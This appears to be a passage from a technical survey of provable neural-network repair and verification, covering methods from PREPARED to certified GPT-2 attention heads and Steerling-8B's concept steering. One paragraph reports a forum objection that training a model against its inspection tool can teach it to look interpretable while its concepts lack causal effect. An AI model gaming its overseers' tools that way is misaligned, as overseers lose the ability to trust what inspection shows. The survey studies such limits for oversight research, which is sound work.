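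In another experiment, they divided the entire valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired all of them together in 102 seconds. That specification covers every valid input, so an edit that satisfies it can't shift violations of these five properties to other valid inputs. Of these edits, this one comes closest to the sorting function's guarantee. But its guarantee applies to each advisory separately, and avoiding a collision depends on a series of them.

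A method's proof also has to be correct, and its code has to match the proof. Tao, Nawas and colleagues found that REASSURE, a 2022 method described as "sound and complete" in its paper's title, returns an incorrect network when two inputs in the same linear piece have conflicting requirements, instead of reporting that it can't repair them. REASSURE also adds a patch for every faulty piece, which in one test increased a network from 150,210 parameters to 318 million.

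### Bounds that work for any weights

APRNN needs a list of corners. A box in five dimensions has 32, but a box around a digit image with 784 pixels has 2 to the power 784, or about 10 to the power 236. PREPARED, Tao and Thakur's 2024 method, calculates upper and lower bounds on the output instead, and writes them as linear inequalities in the unknown weights. In the one-neuron example, it would introduce a variable u for the upper bound and require

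u ≥ 0·w, u ≥ 1·w and u ≤ 0.5.

A linear program then solves for w and u together, giving w = 0.5. In a deeper network, the product of unknown weights in one layer and unknown bounds from the layer before would not be linear. PREPARED therefore edits the weights of only one layer and, in later layers, only the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input.

Calculating bounds this way is a relaxation, meaning it replaces the exact problem with an easier one. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a relaxation as sound if everything the real network can do also satisfies the relaxed constraints. A proof about the relaxed network then also holds for the real network. But the relaxed constraints also allow behavior that the real network can't produce.

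Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the cost with the network

y = 1 − 0.1 ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ runs from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Each ReLU unit can reach 14, so simple bounds give a minimum of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. But the first unit reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, and the second is then at most 2. The true minimum is −0.6. If y must never be negative, changing both weights from −0.1 to −0.0625 would be enough, whereas an editor relying on the simple bounds has to change them to about −0.036. Relaxation makes editing fast, but the edits can be larger than necessary, and sometimes the editor finds none although one exists.

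Tao and Thakur took 423 cases from a 2022 competition for verification tools, each consisting of a network and a property it violated. PREPARED repaired all of them, most within 10 seconds and all within 45. The best alternative they tried, ordinary fine-tuning with a verifier checking the result, repaired 185 within 10 minutes. When a network had to satisfy all its listed properties at once, PREPARED succeeded on 62 of 66 problems. The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't measure how well the repaired networks still performed their original tasks.

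### What the edits cost elsewhere

Other experiments did measure accuracy on ordinary test data. The figures for PRDNN come from the layer whose repair lost the least.

| Method | Network | What the edit had to correct | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | SqueezeNet, photographs | 752 images | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| APRNN | ResNet152, photographs | 50 images | 78.3 | 77.0 |
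| APRNN | VGG19, photographs | 50 images | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| PREPARED | CIFAR10 classifier, small images | boxes around 50 images | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| PREPARED | TinyImageNet classifier, small images | boxes around 50 images | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| PREPARED | BERT, sentiment of sentences | boxes around 66 sentences | 84.1 | 83.5 |

These losses are modest compared with the alternatives. On CIFAR10, accuracy was between 57.1 and 73.6 percent after fine-tuning until a verifier confirmed all 50 boxes. But the small losses were only measured in tests, and none of the three methods proves a limit on them. An edit's contract now has a proof for its first clause but still relies on regression tests for its second.

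An edit can also remove guarantees that the network already had. Before the CIFAR10 edit, a verifier could certify that 75.8 percent of test images kept their correct label under any small change to the pixels, and after the edit it could certify 71.5 percent. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is a net loss of about 430 certificates in exchange for 50 new ones.

The boxes are very small. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the CIFAR10 boxes let each value change by at most 0.5/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so the original is the only image in each box that such a file can store, although the box contains infinitely many points. The TinyImageNet boxes are twice as wide and contain other images that a file can store. For BERT, the larger of the two edits allowed the numbers that represent the text to change by 0.0001, far less than replacing a word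 would normally change them.

### Constraining gradients in Llama and Qwen

The edits discussed so far were made to classifiers and small controllers. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with a method called ProGrad. ProGrad constrains the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. The proof works much like APRNN's, by holding units in a fixed state so that the gradient is linear in the weights being edited.

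Integrated gradients is a technique for estimating how much a model's answer depends on each token. It scores each token by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Tao and Thakur took 100 sentences whose sentiment a small model misjudged and a larger model from the same family judged correctly. They edited the small model, requiring every token's score, after rescaling, to be within 0.05 of the larger model's. About a quarter of the scores met that limit before editing, and all did afterwards. Two ordinary training methods never got above 67 percent, even with 200 sentences and a looser limit.

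Accuracy on other sentences hardly changed for Llama, from 60.6 to 60.7 percent, and rose from 85.9 to 88.2 percent for Qwen, but the proof does not cover these figures. A gradient doesn't determine an output, since 0.5x and 0.5x + 100 have the same gradient everywhere, and the rescaling also discards the overall size of the scores. ProGrad covers only the 100 listed sentences, without any region around them, so it guarantees only that an explanation technique will give certain results on those sentences. A separate constraint would be needed to guarantee what the model writes in a conversation, or even that it labels those 100 sentences correctly.

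### Two repairs from 2026

Ma and colleagues chose a property clearly related to how people want a model to behave. Their method, ProF, repairs classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as credit decisions. For each applicant in a repair set, P contains everyone who differs in a sensitive attribute such as gender or age but is otherwise the same or nearly the same. The specification requires the same decision for everyone in P. ProF first trains the early layers to treat these applicants more alike, then uses a solver to find a change to the last layer that satisfies the specification. It uses tighter bounds than the simple ones in their example.

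The proof covers only the neighborhoods of applicants in the repair set, and some unfair decisions remained outside them. Across the entire input space, ProF reduced unfair decisions by an average of 93 percent, compared with 73 percent for the best earlier method. A classifier that rejects everybody would also satisfy the specification. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues include a small set of ordinary training data in the first step.

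*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) addresses sequences of decisions, which the ACAS Xu repair did not cover. A car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so correcting its last action would be too late. The paper's method, ReachECO, calculates every state the system could reach, and when it finds a possible collision, it works backward to an earlier action that avoids it. If the states reachable at the next step all lie within those reachable now, and none is unsafe, the controller is safe indefinitely. Staying within that set of states is an invariant in the same sense as the sorting function's.

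ReachECO also gives a strong guarantee of specificity. The controllers it repairs divide all possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. A repair changes the action only in chosen cells, so the second clause of the contract holds everywhere else with ε equal to zero. This is possible because each cell's action can be changed separately, like a memory location in a Java program. The proof assumes that the equations for the car's motion are correct or conservative, and the method can return "unknown". Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers in three benchmark tasks.

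*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) constructs sound bounds for many activation functions other than ReLU, which extends the mathematics to more kinds of network. Its method could verify up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. It checks networks with fixed weights, so an editing method would still need bounds that allow the weights to vary.

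### What a polytope can express

Kresse and colleagues point out that safety requirements for physical systems are often easy to state. For example, a car must not hit another road user, and both positions are numbers. Robustness around an image is also easy to specify. P is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and Q is the set of outputs in which the score for "fox" is higher than every other score. Linear inequalities define both sets.

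Nobody knows how to write "do not deceive the user" in that way. Suppose a buyer asks a chatbot about a used car, and it replies that the car has had one owner. The reply is honest if the owner was a person who drove it alone, but true and misleading if the owner was a rental company with hundreds of customers. No region Q of acceptable outputs can separate the two cases, because the output is identical. P would have to do so by describing, with linear inequalities, every conversation in which the reply would mislead. Whether it misleads depends on facts about the car and on what the buyer will infer, and the prompt may contain neither.

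Deception is also hard to specify in terms of the model's output. An inequality on a language model's scores can require one token to rank above another at a certain position, but deception is a property of the whole answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. The same idea can also be phrased in many ways, so forbidding particular tokens would block some honest answers and miss some dishonest ones.

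Tao and Thakur acknowledge this limit: safety properties for chatbots, for example, may be hard or impossible to formalize. But they say researchers are making progress by developing proxy specifications, which are easier to define than the property itself, and by learning specifications from data. *Prophecy* (2025) describes one way to learn them. It looks for patterns of neuron activations that go with a certain output and proves that the pattern implies the output. A repair tool can then use these patterns as its specification, but they come from the network's own behavior, so a person still has to judge whether they describe what the network ought to do.

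Partial specifications have proved useful in ordinary software. For example, an attempt to verify TimSort exposed a crash. A narrow property can also matter for its own sake. Tao and Thakur trained a network to simulate the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then used PREPARED to enforce conservation of mass. The error in mass conservation fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference data, although the network's overall error rose from 0.26 to 0.50 percent. A physicist may well accept the higher overall error, because conservation of mass is something they want in itself.

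A proxy for honesty would be more like BarrierSteer's learned safe region, because proving that an edit satisfies the proxy would not correct any errors in the proxy. More modest properties may suit a language model better. For example, a developer could require that the token that starts a bank transfer always scores below the one that asks for confirmation. Because PREPARED can edit only the last few layers, P could be a region of activations entering those layers, and the developer could check on every request whether the activation was inside it. If it was outside P, the program could block the transfer without relying on the model.

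## Proofs about transformer internals, from toy models to GPT-2

PREPARED bounds a network's output one operation at a time, without using any knowledge of what the network computes. Someone who understood the computation might find a much shorter proof. The sorting function's invariant shortens a proof in this way, by replacing a check of every possible ordering with one short argument about each pass. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried using such understanding to shorten proofs about a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use.

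### Finding the largest of four numbers

Their model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, the component that moves information between token positions. The head gives each position j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function,

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …),

so the attention weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then averages the information at the four positions using these weights.

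Gross and colleagues worked out from the trained parameters how the model finds the largest number. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 with each step up, so it gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, the head puts about 77 percent of its attention on 50, 23 percent on 49 and almost none on 12 and 7. It then raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention that number received, so the model outputs 50.

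A brute-force proof does not use this and runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof relies on the head's output being an average. Suppose the model is right on every input whose largest number is 50, whose last number is 49, and whose remaining places contain at most one other value, such as 12, 50, 12, 49 or 7, 50, 7, 49. Gross and colleagues prove that it must then also be right on the mixed input 12, 50, 7, 49. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs use the pattern in the scores to group all the numbers well below the largest, and assume the worst case for each group.

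The table gives averages over 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guaranteed accuracy falls because an input counts as wrong unless the proof shows that the model gets it right. The refinement in the third row reduces one cause of this underestimate. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 when some condition holds, and another part subtracts 10 under the same condition. Their sum is always zero, but adding the separate minimums of the two parts gives −10. The refinement moves the predictable part of the second term into the first, so the two cancel before any minimums are calculated.

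Understanding the mechanism therefore greatly reduced the computation needed for the proof. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. The guarantee also covers the model's output over every possible input, which none of the steering methods could offer.

The theorem holds for any parameters in this architecture, so after an edit a developer could rerun the 34 million operations and get a valid bound for the new model. This would serve as a regression test covering all 16.8 million inputs. But if the edit made the model use a different mechanism, the bound could become much weaker even if the model still answered correctly.

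Bounds like these can also help to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of two research teams that offered incompatible accounts of how the same model worked, each apparently valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they account for many of the qualities that make an explanation good. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, bounds were tighter for models that more closely followed the simple description of the attention scores, even among proofs of the same length.

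### Small errors that add up

The method works poorly on the parts of the model that nobody has explained. The model computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. Each has one dominant pattern, which the explanation covers, and a small remainder that looks like noise. These remainders mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied. A proof that doesn't multiply them out can't show this, so it has to allow for the worst combination.

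The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but if all the signs agree they add up to 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial. They call these "structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem should get worse in deeper models. Their own model had a single layer and lacked some standard components of a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical error instead of bounding the worst case, which would mean giving up the proof.

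### Circuits that match the model across a region

Work from 2026 proves narrower claims about other networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe produces a certain behavior. A developer might look for one before deciding where to make an edit. To test a circuit, researchers usually fix all the other components at constant values (called patching) and compare the circuit's output with the full network's on sample inputs.

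In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a verifier. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that one proof can bound the difference between the two outputs over a continuous region of inputs. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the outputs stay within the tolerance. The table compares this algorithm with its sample-based version on four sets of images.

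| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Seconds to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 |

All the certified circuits hold across the region by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most sampled circuits failed because they were missing a few components. The sampled search took less than a second.

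A further guarantee covers patching. The circuit's output on certain reference inputs must stay close to the full network's when the other components take any values that some input in the region would produce. Only 33 to 63 percent of circuits found with the usual constants met this requirement. It gives developers a guarantee of specificity, because an edit outside the circuit can't change the output on the reference inputs by more than the tolerance if it sets the other components to such values.

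The last guarantee, minimality, is hard to define. Suppose three components contribute x, 5 and −5 to an output. Removing any one of them changes the output, but removing the 5 and the −5 together doesn't, so the circuit isn't minimal even though no single component can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem if adding components can never make a valid circuit invalid. That condition holds for certain combinations of the other two guarantees. They tested only vision models and acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks.

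### Two attention heads in GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) extended proofs about internal mechanisms to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in its first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as "duplicate-token heads". When a name is repeated, these heads attend to its first appearance. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head's main target would stay the same under small changes to the input.

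The changes are to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Every entry of every vector may move by up to a radius ε. To certify a head, the method takes the score of each rival position minus the score of the main target and proves that this difference stays negative. Attention scores multiply two vectors that both vary, so the difference is roughly a quadratic function of the changes. With only two changes, α₁ and α₂, each between −1 and 1, it might be

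−4 + 2α₁ − α₂ + 0.5α₁² + 0.4α₁α₂.

Letting every term take its largest value gives −4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. This is below zero, which certifies that the rival can never overtake the target. The bound is somewhat loose because no single choice of α₁ and α₂ maximizes every term. The true maximum is −0.9.

At a radius of 0.0005, head 0.10 was certified on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on one. At 0.001, head 0.10 was still certified on 95 percent of them, but at 0.002 neither head could be certified on any sentence.

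Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the gap invisible to ordinary inspection. With unchanged inputs, head 0.10 showed the expected pattern on all 60 sentences and head 0.1 on only 36. But ordinary inspection would not have predicted the size of the gap, because head 0.6 showed the pattern on only 31 sentences and still kept its certificate on 47 percent at the smallest radius.

A head can also be certified as stable without being useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads, then had to choose one head to remove. The more stable head was nearly inert. Over 20 training runs, the models averaged 84.5 percent accuracy under attack when the certificates determined which head to remove, compared with 78.5 percent when a standard measure of sensitivity did.

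### How much the GPT-2 certificates cover

Each certified region is so small that it contains no prompt other than the one it surrounds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest word swap. The regions do contain some internal edits, but a steering vector added to the embeddings would fit inside the smallest region only if none of its 768 entries exceeded 0.0005 in absolute value, which limits its length to about 0.014.

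Zhang and colleagues built regions of a different shape for BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. Each region contained five paraphrases of a sentence, and the regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual ones. Depending on the set of paraphrases, one head kept its main target in 43 to 57 percent of cases and the other in 0 to 57 percent. These regions do contain real text, but all five paraphrases must have the same number of tokens.

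The first-layer results are proofs, but the guarantee is weaker for later layers. There, the method approximates everything before the layer with a linear map and adds an error term to cover the difference. A fully proved error term is available, but the reported results use an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2. On a small artificial transformer, the proved error term was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate. Searches for counterexamples found none in 450 cases, which is good test evidence, but the certificates for later layers are only as reliable as the estimate.

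In the second layer of GPT-2 small, the method certified 47.9 percent of cases at a radius of 0.001. Attacks failed to change the head's target in 78.1 percent of cases, so loose bounds may account for up to 30 percentage points of the shortfall. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of cases at half that radius, while attacks failed in 90.9 percent. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

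Zhang and colleagues also tried to certify that GPT-2 small's most likely next token would not change. At a radius of 0.002, they succeeded on 45 of 50 prompts when they compared that token with only the 19 next most likely ones, and on 20 of 50 when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. These guarantees cover the model's output, but only for one token and within a region that contains no other prompt, and they still depend on the sampled error term.

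### Why text is harder than pixels

A verifier can cover infinitely many images with a few inequalities because pixel values vary continuously. Prompts are discrete, and there are far too many to list. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 50,257.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker that only queries the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt to be sure of never approving a harmful model. Suppose a checker approves a model after trying every prompt except one. A second model could give the same answers on those prompts and a harmful answer on the last. The checker would receive the same answers from both models, so it would approve the second one too.

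This limit does not apply to a proof that reads the parameters, such as the cubic proof for the four-number model. A developer can also restrict the inputs and outputs to a more manageable set. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for a small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. For each part description, it turns the model's possible outputs into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. An existing program can then check the chain. *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a model's outputs satisfy a property.

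Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each transition. Computer scientists have algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties. To build the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and enter the model's output for each combination. If every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model exactly on texts up to a chosen length.

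Like the list of prompts, the table gets too large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, beginnings and endings of up to two tokens would require about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the translation for a one-layer transformer but have not tried it on a real one. They suggest several ways to shrink the table, but it is not known whether any of them would keep the automaton accurate.

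### Tighter bounds on attention

Other researchers have looked for better bounds on a single attention step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the lowest possible value of a head's weighted average when each position's score is known only to lie in an interval. They prove that the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its interval, which leaves 65,536 combinations for 16 tokens. Only 17 of these need checking, because at the minimum the positions with the lowest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. The positions can therefore be sorted by value, leaving only 17 places to divide them.

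In small image models, this raised the share of handwritten zeros and ones that the verifier could certify from 20.3 to 77.8 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using the score intervals alone. Any further improvement has to account for how a token's score and value change together. For example, if a change to a token raises its score but lowers its value, a bound that treats the two separately allows for a combination that can't happen.

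*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) links the two. Its method bounds how far one head's output can move along a chosen direction, which could be a steering vector or a probe's direction. Halving the size of the permitted changes cuts the method's error to about a quarter, while the error from using score intervals alone only halves. On every head of GPT-2 small, the method's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a widely used verifier, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The calculation took a median of 22 seconds for a head reading from the fifth token and 382 seconds for one reading from the thirteenth.

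Ataei also proves that no fast method can succeed on every head, assuming that P does not equal NP. This holds even with two tokens if both can vary continuously within boxes and one of them is the query, the token from which the head is reading. Once the scores can shift by a moderate amount, even getting within 0.5 percent of the output's range is too hard in the worst case.

Perhaps surprisingly, real word swaps are easier. Suppose each position has a short list of permitted tokens. With the query fixed, a token at position j contributes e^(sⱼ) to the total attention and has value hⱼ along the chosen direction, so the head's output is

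(e^(s₁)h₁ + e^(s₂)h₂ + …) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

This exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

e^(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + e^(s₂)(h₂ − λ) + … > 0.

Each term now depends on one token, so a program can choose the best token for each position separately. Say the first position can have weight 1 and value 4, or weight 3 and value 2, and the second can have weight 1 and value 0, or weight 2 and value 1.5. For λ = 2, the best terms are 1 × (4 − 2) = 2 and 2 × (1.5 − 2) = −1. Their sum is positive, so the output can exceed 2. For λ = 2.5, the best terms are 1.5 and −2. Their sum is negative, so the output can't exceed 2.5. Repeating the test with values of λ in between gives tighter bounds on the true maximum, 7/3.

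To allow for different queries, the program repeats the search for each token on the query's list. With 20 permitted tokens at each of ten positions, there are about 10 trillion prompts, but the program computes only about 4,000 scores. The result is exact for one head, but it applies directly to words only in the first layer, where the input at each position depends on a single token. In later layers, each activation depends on all the tokens before it, so the positions don't vary independently.

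### Changing the model to make a proof possible

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, edited a model to make it easier to verify. The model is about the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads. The behavior studied is choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark.

Somani first removed the model's normalization steps, which are hard to encode in a proof. This barely affected how well the model predicted text. Somani then searched the resulting model for an existing circuit and found some that were nearly correct. For the similar task of choosing a closing bracket, one circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The first circuit with no errors on new prompts included all 144 heads. So Somani instead built a circuit by replacing an attention head with a short program that selects positions by simple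 rules.

The resulting circuit has just three connections. In 67 seconds, a program proved that it picks the correct mark on 1,280 listed prompts. Running the circuit on those prompts would have been enough to check this, as Somani acknowledges, but the proof also covers internal edits. It establishes that the choice stays the same if every entry of the circuit's final activation changes by up to 0.01. If m is the gap between the scores of the two marks and u is the difference between the weights that produce them, such a change can reduce the gap by at most

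0.01 × (|u₁| + |u₂| + …).

With m = 2 and u = (3, −1), the reduction is at most 0.04, so the choice cannot flip. In the real circuit, adding a steering vector at this point could not flip the choice on any listed prompt if all the vector's entries were within the limit.

This guarantee has the form a developer would want for an edit, but it covers only the circuit, not the whole model. When Somani disabled the new head and another head, the full model still chose the correct mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts because it had a second route to the answer. A developer who edited the verified head to change how the model closes quotations might therefore see almost no effect. The guarantee also depends on the list of prompts, since the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit was wrong.

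### Could AI-written proofs lower the cost?

People do some of the work these proofs require. Jason Gross devised the strategies for the four-number model and wrote the formal proofs. AI agents already do comparable work for ordinary software, as in the proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries, so they might also reduce the labor of finding and checking such strategies for neural networks.

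The software results are only indirect evidence for this. Programmers build code from parts with intended purposes, which gives a prover invariants to look for, whereas Gross and colleagues suspect that some of what happens in a network has no short explanation. An AI prover would also face the same limits on querying a model and the same hard worst cases for attention. Those limits don't rule out short proofs about particular trained networks, and AI could help most there by finding explanations that people have missed.

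## Steerling-8B: a language model built to be edited

Somani had to replace part of a finished model because its circuits were too tangled to verify. A more ambitious approach is to train the whole model with separable parts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that edits to ordinary networks are unreliable because ordinary training never creates separate parts to edit. It rewards a model only for predicting text, and a model can do that well with thousands of concepts mixed in the same numbers. Researchers who then use probes and sparse autoencoders are looking for a structure that may not exist.

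In February, their company, Guide Labs, released Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that routes its predictions through labeled concepts. As of August, it was the largest public language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

### The concept module

Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million passages of text, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". It trained an annotator to label Steerling-8B's training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B learned to predict both the text and the labels.

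The concept module comes after the model's last layer, just before the step that turns an activation into token scores. It splits the activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Each known concept has its own vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k is the sum of those vectors weighted by their activations. The term u is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's weights w, so

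score = k·w + u·w + ε·w,

and the first two terms break down further into one contribution per concept.

Suppose h is (3, 2) and the token "cream" has weights (1, 0.5), which gives a score of 4. The known concept "dessert" has vector (2, 0) and activation 0.9, so it adds (1.8, 0) to h and 1.8 to the score. A discovered concept adds (0, 1) to h and 0.5 to the score. The residual is (1.2, 1), which contributes the remaining 1.7. If a developer sets the activation of "dessert" to zero and leaves the other parts unchanged, the score for "cream" falls by exactly 1.8.

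This guarantee holds for every prompt, apart from rounding. It covers the token scores, because no layers follow the edit, whereas the steering formula's guarantee covered only h·s in the middle of the network. But it applies to one prediction at a time, and each token the model writes affects later predictions.

The guarantee would also hold if the concept vectors were random. The three parts would still add up to h, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Renaming "dessert" as "tax law" would not change the sum either. Only measurements can show whether the concepts account for most of h, whether their labels are right, and whether suppressing a concept removes the behavior it names.

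### Do the concepts mean what their labels say?

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that, on text held out from training, the concept module supplies more than 84 percent of the contributions to token scores, counting negative contributions by their size. In the example, the figure would be 2.3 out of 4, or about 58 percent. Dropping the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

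These results suggest that the model's predictions don't depend mostly on the residual, but the 84 percent includes the discovered concepts, which nobody labeled in advance. The model learns these by reconstructing what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts. If the single vector for "dessert" misses part of what the model uses to write about desserts, training pushes the missing part into the discovered concepts, where it would remain after a developer suppressed "dessert".

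The June version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a test of the concept library's labels. People looked at the words most associated with a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72. These ratings support the library, but they don't test the vectors that the model later learned. In a separate test of those vectors, a judge model compared each sampled concept's name with the tokens its vector raises most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

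A label can also be accurate but incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept whose activation also carries information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. To limit leakage, for part of training they give the module the correct labels instead of the model's own estimates. They also penalize correlation between the known and discovered parts. That penalty, like LEACE's condition, covers only linear relationships.

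A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the training method. It compares the method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to inspect it, which can teach the model to satisfy the tool. It argues that a model trained to match concept labels might look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This goes too far for the last stage, where changing a concept's activation changes the scores by a known amount. But the training loss rewards the model for activating "dessert" on text about desserts, even if the activation also carries other information or the information about desserts also travels by other routes. The company concedes this part of the objection by acknowledging leakage.

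### Suppressing a concept in practice

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to set its contribution to zero in the concept module. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit. The arithmetic describes this edit exactly, but related concepts can still produce the same words.

The method in the June paper is more forceful. It pushes activations away from the concept in the earlier layers, where the exact arithmetic no longer predicts the result, and then lowers the scores of associated tokens. If a is the dot product of the concept's direction with a token's weights, and s is the strength, the token's score falls by

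s · max(a, 0).

The formula uses a maximum because plain subtraction raised the scores of some unrelated tokens. The concept for academic and commercial publishing points away from tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", so subtracting it made the model more likely to write them. The corrected formula leaves those tokens' scores alone, but it lowers the scores of tokens tied to publishing in every context. One of these is "Penguin", so the edit would also make the model less likely to write that token in an article about Antarctica.

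Guide Labs' own tests are encouraging. Nguyen steered the model toward 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. A judge model's average score for the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84 percent of its original quality score. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that concept control cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 80 to 29 percent, using methods that included copying the concept activations of "I cannot help with that" over those of a harmful prompt. The company says this did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of Llama, so the comparison is also between two different models. The drop in harmful answers also doesn't measure specificity.

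The design seems to reduce general ability only slightly. The company reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the averages for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### An outside test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct its medical errors. They gave the model descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. It missed 85 of 132 urgent cases written by a physician. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and compared the results with those from changing random concepts.

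| Edit | Missed hazards now caught (of 85) | Caught hazards now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high levels from caught cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Editing the hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones. Setting the hazard concepts to zero should have made the model miss more hazards, yet it corrected almost as many errors as raising them did. This suggests that the edits mostly changed answers at random.

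Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concepts contributing almost nothing, because 99.92 percent of their activations were below 0.01. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it still leaves about 27 of the 33,732 known concepts active at a time, which is reasonable for a short passage. The hazard concepts' activations are better evidence. They differed by only 0.002 on average between caught and missed cases, so whatever separated those cases was probably elsewhere in the model.

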